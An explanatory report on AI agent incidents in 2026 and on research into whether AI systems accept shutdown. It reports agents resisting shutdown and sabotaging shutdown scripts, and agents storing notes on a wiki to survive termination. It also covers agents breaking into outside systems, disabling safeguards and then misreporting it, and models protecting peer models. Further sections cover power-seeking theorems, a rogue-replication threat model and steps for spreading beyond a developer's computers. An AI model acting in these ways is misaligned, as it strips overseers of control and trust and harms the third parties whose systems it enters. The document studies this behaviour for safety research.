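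Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in cybersecurity tests that people had mistakenly connected to the internet. Hindustan Times reports that Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort, then accessed someone else's system and read a user's personal information.

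In these tests, the company told the models to attack something and then gave them a route to real targets. The people who set up the tests were mainly at fault, although the research model backed off, which suggests that a model can sometimes recognise such a mistake. Google had a similar problem when its Gemini model hacked three companies during cybersecurity experiments, according to Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026).

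The UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of agents, and in 10 of the tests (about 8%) the agents took unauthorised actions, 19 in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Hindustan Times reports that the models showed a tendency towards social engineering, or manipulating people to get access or information. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents took the unauthorised actions online. A few runs with many actions each could produce the split between the two models, so it does not prove that Mythos 5 is more dangerous.

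Some incidents arose outside cybersecurity tests. In June, OpenAI's agents used a public German wiki without permission to exchange information. They posted ways around restrictions and information to preserve in case individual agents were terminated. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page with a title beginning "ZZZ" so it would last longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agentic model from Alibaba, reported that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised connections to outside computers.

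In September OpenAI began publishing reports on such incidents under a new disclosure framework. In one of the first six, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that by early October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI also disclosed cases in which agents disabled safeguards and then misreported what they had done. One of these agents, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, switched off automatic alerts, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026).

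The email scripts that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November came from an internal research model in training. Schock (2026), in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*, reports that the model's task was to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the system summarised the conversation to save space. The agent then looked for a script about vehicle costs, which the user had never mentioned. When it found none, it proposed a tool that would copy emails to an extra address, and in its reasoning it called the recipient an "attacker". It continued even after seeing the real task again. Nobody received an email, but the case shows that an agent can drift into harmful work during a harmless task, even when it isn't facing an impossible test.

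### What these cases had to do with release

The table compares four sets of incidents during testing or training with one incident in ordinary use, in which OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails.

| Case | Had the developer released the model? | Did people misconfigure the test? | How long did detection take? | Did people regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Mostly no; GPT-5.6 Sol took part with reduced safeguards | Disputed | 8 days from the break-in to OpenAI's alert | Yes, by 29 July |
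| Anthropic's four incidents | At least one model was internal | Yes, by connecting the tests to the internet | Unclear | No continuing activity reported |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | No | Unclear | Minutes, but the run continued for two hours | Yes |
| OpenAI email scripts | No | No such error reported | Unclear | The agent never ran the scripts |
| OpenClaw and Yue's emails | Yes | Not a test | Yue noticed while it was deleting them | Yes, after it had deleted more than 200 |

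The dispute in the first row is over how the agents escaped. OpenAI blames a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the agents exploited configuration errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The accounts are partly compatible, because OpenAI acknowledges giving agents shared credentials for the service. A software flaw may explain how the agents reached the internet, but OpenAI had decided to resume the tests the day before.

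Several of these incidents involved models that the public could not use. Testing meant to reveal dangers before release can also create them, because developers use their newest models and sometimes turn safeguards off. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. A government that regulated only public release would therefore miss some of the riskiest uses of a model.

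Release mattered more to whether people could regain control. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents on systems they could shut down, and Yue could stop OpenClaw because it was running on her computer. None of the cases shows whether people could regain control of a model once strangers had its weights.

### What the incident counts measure

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tracks incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. It counted about 340 in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, an average of 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March.

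Those figures count public posts on the social network X in which users say an AI agent ignored instructions, deceived them or tried to get around restrictions. A Russian news report, *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026), notes that the observatory does not compare the number of these posts with the total number of interactions with AI. The count therefore depends on how many people use agents, how active they are on X and how willing they are to report problems. If twice as many people used agents and the agents behaved as before, the number of reports could double.

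The recent figures are also uneven. The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). That implies roughly five a day in June, about half the rate at the March peak. The reliability of agents probably did not change that much between March and July. News of the Hugging Face intrusion came out in the second half of July and may have prompted more people to post about their own problems.

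The observatory has tried to account for changes in public attention. In a report on its first five months, quoted by SoylentNews, it found that credible incidents related to scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of harmful goals, increased 4.9-fold. Online discussion of scheming grew 1.7-fold over the same period, so attention alone is unlikely to explain the increase. But developers were also releasing more capable agents, and people were presumably giving them more work. The comparison does not correct for that. None of the incidents was catastrophic.

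A count of posts on X also leaves out most of what happens inside AI companies. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly reported 27 of them. The complaint mentions Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and a foreign government's databases containing health information. These allegations remain unproven, and 80 incidents does not mean 80 successful attacks. *OpenAI被指隱瞞80宗事故 遭加州控告漠視公眾安全*, by 韓, reports that OpenAI described most of the cases as low-level with limited impact.

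Mapping Ignorance cites a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. This number is not comparable to California's 80 or the observatory's 340, because each count uses a different threshold for an incident. Companies would have to publish the number of serious incidents per million tasks, using the same definition each month, to show whether agents are becoming less reliable. The observatory has called on them to monitor and disclose serious incidents, which would be a first step toward such a measure.

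People may also blame AI agents for events the agents did not cause. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. The US Homeland Security Secretary said an unnamed contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence was the cause, although he himself was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The officials and companies involved reported no evidence of malicious AI activity.

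### Did the agents "go rogue"?

Stuart Russell regards the Hugging Face intrusion as a significant loss of control. He told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit that agents had broken into Hugging Face and then come back to take over a large part of OpenAI, and that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure.

OpenAI's report supports part of this. On 19 July, agents obtained administrator rights over a cluster of the company's computers. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) adds that agents had hacked internal systems to cheat on tests or move around more freely. At least some of the agents that took over the cluster ran on a different internal model in a separate test, so they were not simply the same agents returning from Hugging Face. They regained access using material that earlier agents had left behind. This is also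 worrying because stopping one group of agents does not help much if the next group can pick up its tools.

Deven Desai, the technology law scholar whose "War Games" argument treats such behaviour as predictable, objects to the word "rogue". In his Mapping Ignorance article, he says the word suggests that the agents were beyond their makers' control and that the companies could have done little. The warnings of June and July support him. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, and the company did stop it on 20 July, soon after investigating the alert. For most of the time in between, the company's main problem was a lack of understanding of what was happening, rather than an inability to intervene.

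Desai attributes the agents' behaviour to nobody having specified their limits. This explanation is less convincing, because OpenAI had set limits by isolating them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined it anyway. The agents reasoned that research into cheating would be useful to the group, and they generally tended to help their "peers".

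The agents also departed from their assigned goals. An agent that ruins its own chance of passing a test so that others can learn from the attempt is no longer trying to pass it. OpenAI describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". People still played a large part in this behaviour, because OpenAI had trained its research model to persist and collaborate. The training appears to have worked, but the agents applied it to a project nobody had approved.

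An AI agent can take control of a system away from its owner without malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as somewhat cautious and mapping out what it could do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

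Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, prefer the word "feral", which they use for something that was once tame but slipped out of control, like goats that people brought to an island and that then destroyed its vegetation. The word avoids suggesting that AI agents rebelled. However, they also apply it to printing and the telegraph, whose effects on society went beyond what their inventors planned, so it does not help much in describing what a particular agent did.

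Russell is right that control failed, and Desai is right that the company could have prevented much of the damage. The word "rogue" is harmful when it makes people overlook what the company could have done. But avoiding the word can lead companies to conclude that they only need better passwords and firewalls, which would not remove the agents' tendency to join such an attack.

### How serious were the losses of control?

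Nearly all these cases are Deviations, the mildest of the three degrees on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. The email scripts caused no harm outside the training run. Yue lost emails, and some of Anthropic's tests affected outsiders' data and systems, but nothing suggests losses near the $1.4 billion threshold for Bounded loss of control.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits the Deviation category less well. Its known damage was modest enough for a Deviation, mainly repairs and staff time. California says the attack occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks. However, a Deviation should also be easy to contain, and this intrusion was not. OpenAI thought it had dealt with the problem on 6 July, but agents found another way out within days. The case therefore had some of the difficulty of a Bounded loss.

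No incident came close to Strict loss of control, the most severe degree. But in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. The first claim is well supported, because the agents did together what probably none of them would have managed alone. We can only guess whether there will be another warning before a much worse incident, but the smaller incidents that companies disclosed in the following months suggest there will be more chances to learn.

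### The pauses that followed

In August OpenAI slowed its training. In an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The company paused training of Astra, its next major model, for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold while it added new safeguards. It also moved computing power to alignment research and monitoring.

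These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent got out of its isolated environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but no automatic mechanism stopped the run, which continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. Detection had improved greatly since July, but the delay now came after detection, because a person had to decide to stop the run and then do it.

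Five days later OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. Infobae reports that, according to California, the pause lasted only five days and work had resumed by 1 October. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

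By 21 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay had given the company time to strengthen its controls, but in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes its finding that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and performed about as well on most alignment tests.

A pause helps if the developer uses it to fix what went wrong, and outsiders cannot judge that from its length. In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the access also helps OpenAI meet commitments from an agreement with the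 White House. The evaluators can report what they find, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop a training run.

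## Would an advanced AI let itself be switched off?

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, people eventually stopped the agents. An operator can end an agent's program or withdraw its access, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Or the operator can tell the agent to stop, which gives it a chance to save its work but fails if it doesn't comply. A capable agent might also make the first method harder, for example by disabling the program that would shut it down. Researchers were debating whether advanced AI would have a reason to do this long before any AI system could.

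### Why most goals favour staying on

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly intelligent systems would tend to protect themselves and seek power, whatever their goals. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a general version of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis. Under this thesis, some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Staying switched on is one such aim. An agent translating a book won't finish if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence.

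In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that this thesis combines the claim that power would help an agent achieve most goals with the claim that the agent will therefore pursue power. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system might likewise have aims that outweigh staying on. He adds that the argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

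To show that modern systems understand such limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But this is weak evidence about what an agent would do, since it is easier to describe the right action than to take it. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so despite recognising in their reasoning that it was unethical.

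### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model of decision-making called a Markov decision process. The model has a finite number of states. In each state, an agent chooses an action that leads to another state, and chance may affect which one. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal agent chooses the actions that bring the most reward over time.

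One definition of an agent's power in a given state is how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down must stay in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

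The main result is that in many environments where somebody can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For example, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward might be able to shut down or reach any of three other final states. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping that reward with each other state's reward in turn produces three new reward functions, and under all of them the agent should stay on. Shutdown is therefore optimal for only about one reward function in four. With 99 other final states, the share would be one in a hundred.

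This proves that the tendency does not depend on giving the machine human instincts. But the proof is about optimal agents, and Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend the theory to the behaviour that systems actually learn. They also made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theory to many other ways of making decisions, provided that someone can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes by changing its settings. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner still limits the prediction for trained systems to cases "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

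A trained system may have learned a collection of habits that worked in training instead of a single quantity to maximise. Developers also don't choose reward functions at random, so a count of all possible reward functions is weak evidence about the ones that training is likely to produce.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) tried to bring the theory closer to how agents are trained. They assumed that an agent behaves optimally in the situations it met in training, and that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function consistent with that behaviour. They then constructed an unfamiliar situation in which avoiding shutdown earns more reward under most of those functions.

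In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects to the assumption that every reward function is equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is very unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Current AI models also apply lessons from familiar situations to new ones. The objection is convincing, but it does not show that a model will apply the lesson its developers intended. Models can instead learn an unintended goal and pursue it in new situations, a known problem called goal misgeneralisation.

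### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

If staying on is useful for most goals, developers may have to design agents to accept shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) called an agent corrigible if it meets four conditions:

- It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
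- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last condition the problem would be trivial, because a machine that does nothing meets the other two. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and any subagents have actually shut down, because an agent could obey the command and leave its subagents running.

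Thornley proves that agents with preferences that seem ordinary will try to influence whether their shutdown button is pressed. Suppose an agent values continuing its work at 10 and the outcome after shutdown at 4. If it does nothing, there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. It can reduce that chance to 10% by hiding the button, or raise it to 90% by provoking someone.

| What the agent does | Chance of shutdown | Expected value to the agent |
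|---|---|---|
| Hides the button | 10% | 9.4 |
| Leaves it alone | 50% | 7.0 |
| Provokes someone into pressing it | 90% | 4.6 |

An AI agent that values staying on more than being shut down would hide its shutdown button. If it valued being shut down more, it would provoke someone into pressing the button. It has no reason to interfere only if it values both outcomes exactly equally, and then any small improvement to one of them gives it a reason to interfere.

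The proof makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome. It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes it ranks equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices. Finally, it judges interfering with the button only by the results.

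Thorstad focuses on the final assumption. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to, because the command changes what it prefers. A request to shut down could change an AI agent's preferences in the same way, because it is evidence that people expect something bad to happen if the agent continues. An agent that respects people's wishes would also see a difference between ignoring a request to stop and acting when nobody has asked it to stop.

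This shows how to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but only for an agent that already cares what people want. Thorstad thinks that those who predict catastrophe have to show that AI systems will lack such concern. That is a fair demand, because he is discussing whether a system would continue towards an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. But in a more ordinary case, such as a company trying to stop an agent from deleting files, the agent could care a good deal about people's wishes and still decide that they would want it to finish.

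### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's solution is to drop the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The agent would prefer one outcome to another only if both lasted equally long. It would prefer ten minutes of good work to ten minutes of bad work, but would have no preference between ten minutes of good work and an hour of it.

Having no preference between a short run and a long run is different from valuing them equally. An agent that values them equally will prefer the long run if it comes with a small extra reward, but an agent with no preference may still have none. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* explains that such an agent keeps separate rankings for short and long runs, and cannot be represented as maximising a single utility function. Economists and philosophers have argued that people's preferences are often incomplete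 too.

Thorstad describes simple grid games in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way. An agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. The training rewards it for collecting as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, and for choosing randomly between short and long games. The researchers measured this randomness with the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each game length. With two lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and an even split scores the maximum of 1. The trained agents scored close to the maximum for both coin collection and randomness.

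Thorstad objects that this behaviour can make an agent miss out on large rewards. If a game offers one coin in its short version and ten in its long version, an ordinary agent always chooses the long version and gets ten, whereas an agent that chooses randomly averages 5.5. If the long version offered a thousand coins, the random agent would still choose it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues recognise this drawback. It might be acceptable in an agent whose operator decides how long it should run, but less so in one that has to keep a hospital's computers working.

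An agent that chooses randomly when it can postpone shutdown without giving anything up would postpone it half the time, so it also would not reliably obey a shutdown order. Proponents hope that it would not make sacrifices or deceive anyone to gain more time. The grid games are far from testing whether this holds for a system that can negotiate with its operator.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a case of a machine assisting a person and argues that the machine needs incomplete preferences as well as uncertainty. The argument for uncertainty comes from an earlier, simpler model.

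### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that wants what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately and bypass the person's control, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, giving the person the chance to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The expected value of acting is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot gains 2 on average by leaving the off switch alone.

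But people sometimes block good actions or allow bad ones. If the chance of such a mistake is e, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 2e, or 9 − 11e. This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, about 18%. If the robot thinks the person makes mistakes more often than that, it does better by acting without permission.

The robot's own certainty matters too. The table shows how much it gains or loses by waiting instead of acting.

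| Chance that the person errs | Robot 90% sure the action is good | Robot 99% sure | Robot certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 1% | +1.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 10% | +0.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| 20% | −0.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 |

A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off, even if that person never makes mistakes, and it loses if the person might make one. At 99% certainty, it waits only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the general rule that the robot should compare the value of waiting with the value of its better alternative, either acting or switching itself off. A robot that is too sure what the person wants, and knows that the person is irrational, has less reason to let the person switch it off.

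Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines that are uncertain about their aims. But a more capable machine may become more certain, and may decide that its operator has worse judgment than it does. People lose little when it ignores them if it is right about both. However, the machine cannot tell whether it is right, and if it is wrong, it will ignore people in exactly the cases for which they need the off switch. Their off-switch game also assumes that the robot wants what is good for the person, which is much of what developers are trying to achieve. The game is therefore more useful as advice to designers than as a prediction about language models, which nobody has shown to make decisions this way.

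### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, tested whether language models would interfere with their own shutdown. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), each model was given a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that its computer would shut down. The model could comply and leave the problems unfinished, or it could alter or disable the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of the first 100 runs.

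When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied once given the instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted even without it. Critics replied that the instruction to allow shutdown conflicted with the one to finish the task. The researchers then told the models to allow shutdown even if they had not finished, and one model, codex-mini, still prevented it in 47% of tests.

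A later version of the study covered thirteen models, with 1,000 runs for each condition. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when not instructed to allow it. With such an instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction" reduced its rate to 2%.

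Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure, saying that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. The two accounts probably describe instructions placed in different parts of the prompt. Schlatter and colleagues had already found that models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where a developer puts general rules, than in the user's message. They had expected the opposite, because OpenAI says it trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions.

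The researchers also tested the models for self-preservation. Resistance to shutdown rose substantially in all of them when a message warned that the computer held the only copy of the model and that it would "never run again". The researchers doubted that this proved much, because the models had probably detected that the situation was fictional. They said the models of July 2025 posed no significant threat because those models could not yet carry out long plans.

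### Ambiguous instructions or resistance?

Researchers at Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment to examine the cause. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they counted a model as non-compliant unless it immediately ran the command that would trigger shutdown, so a model that first looked around or tried to save its answers also failed. This was stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage.

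| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Share of 1,000 runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and it should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully over 500 runs. All three models complied every time if the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths. When Gemini did not comply, its reasoning showed that it was trying to complete the task or keep its progress, and often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment is better evidence of accidents from unclear instructions than of models pursuing their own agenda, but accepts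 that the clearer wording may not work in other settings.

A small independent replication supports this. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger study. With DeepMind's wording, it resisted in none of 100 runs. When a commenter on Palisade's post described the problems as a game in which the model scored points for allowing shutdown, o3 resisted in none of 100 runs and codex-mini in one.

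Palisade's researchers accept that a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour. According to Live Science, they think ambiguity and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation", since some models kept resisting under very explicit instructions. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* says that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. The researchers also acknowledge that most experiments of this kind only prove that a behaviour can occur, and reveal less about when and why it does.

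The two sides therefore disagree more about what the behavior implies than about what happened. A critic commenting on DeepMind's post argued that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will avoid shutdown to finish a task, even without a survival instinct. A defender of the post replied that the source of the goal matters, because another instruction can override a goal that came from the user's instructions but may not override a lasting goal that the model acquired in training.

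The critic is right that an agent doesn't have to fear death to be dangerous. But the DeepMind result shows that a sentence or two was enough to overcome these models' drive to finish. An operator still has to know in advance which sentence is needed. The earlier wording seemed clear enough to most people, yet 16% of Gemini's runs failed the strict test. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

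### Tests on 2026 models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on newer models. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming and other computer tasks, then recorded what each of seven models did next. They used 50 recordings from each of three sources, six versions of the request and ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

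An agent has good reason to doubt some requests to stop, because an attacker could hide one in a file the agent reads. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the agents check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. With this check available, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work.

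The researchers also tested the models without giving them a way to verify requests. In a third experiment, they hid unauthorised requests to stop in the task data, so stopping was the wrong response. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 show a trade-off between the two problems.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden, unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
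| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check on who was asking, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped when its operator told it to, but it also stopped for almost anyone else. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the unauthorised requests to stop, but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request on these tasks. This suggests that much of the apparent resistance is doubt about who is asking, and that developers can reduce it.

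The check did not prevent every failure, and 61% of the failures in the developers' recordings came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 replied that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But the 61% also includes some agents that agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion than resistance.

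In most failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the agent issued its next command without explicitly refusing to stop, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them. Failure rates also varied with the wording of the request and the setting. In the developers' recordings, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, compared with its average of 6.1% there.

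These rates are much lower than the 88% to 95% in Palisade's study, but the results are not directly comparable. In that condition, Palisade's models were not told to allow shutdown and had to act to prevent it, whereas the agents in *ShutdownMod* received a direct order and only had to obey it. Palisade has since tested a robot controlled by a language model. In February 2026 it reported that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the robot's resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

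Other experiments in 2026 tested whether one model would protect another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in 99.7% of trials run by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with. A Google DeepMind team separately found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was, and that businesses hardly ever write such prompts. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language, so DeepMind's explanation doesn't seem to account for her result. However, the 99.7% rate comes from a scenario that researchers designed and is not an estimate of how often this happens in workplaces.

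### Stopping a system in ordinary use

The theory predicts that systems that consistently maximise a goal will avoid shutdown unless their design gives them a reason to accept it. The tests involve language models that mostly pursue whatever goal is in their instructions. These models usually stop when told to, but some carry on to finish the job. Neither the theory nor the tests establish how often agents in ordinary use resist shutdown, or whether a model with a lasting goal from its training would resist more strongly. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* tells policymakers that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions "to avoid being shut down". The behaviour is real, but DeepMind's experiments give reason to doubt the motive this wording implies.

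Biyani and colleagues also did not test whether an agent would try to prevent people from asking it to stop. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would have received a perfect score. They blocked the agents' commands, so an agent saying it was stopping did not prove that every process would have ended. Outside such tests, OpenAI's agents left notes on a German wiki in case someone terminated them, which suggests that agents can prepare for shutdown.

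An operator can end an agent's program without the agent's cooperation. If a company's agents ignored 0.3% of a million requests to stop, there would be 3,000 failures, but most would do little harm if the company could shut down those agents from outside within seconds. In Palisade's experiments, the models could edit the script that was supposed to stop them. An obvious improvement is to keep the off switch on a separate system that the agent cannot reach, which works whatever the agent's motives are. That system has to be secure, though, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights over a cluster of the company's own computers.

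After an open-weight release, each holder controls whether their own copy is switched off and can fine-tune it to remove any training to accept shutdown. Switching off one computer does not stop an agent that has already copied itself to another.

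## Could an AI system spread beyond its developer's computers, and could it be stopped?

An AI system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself on another computer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a copy only if it includes the weights, the agent's own program and the software needed to run them, and if no person supervised the copying. The weights alone are not a working copy, because they do nothing until other software runs them.

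METR, whose staff later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, set out a "rogue replication" threat model (a description of how some harm could come about) in 2024. It treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR, such an agent would have to earn money, obtain computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt to obstacles such as security measures.

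### Escape and deliberate launch

An agent could start spreading because a hosted model escaped from its developer, or because a person launched an open-weight model and told it to spread. The steps are the same in both cases, but how difficult they are differs greatly between the two.

| Step | Hosted model that escapes | Open-weight model that someone launches |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Copy a very large, guarded file out of the developer's systems | Download them |
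| Find hardware | Probably many advanced chips | One or two advanced chips for a smaller model |
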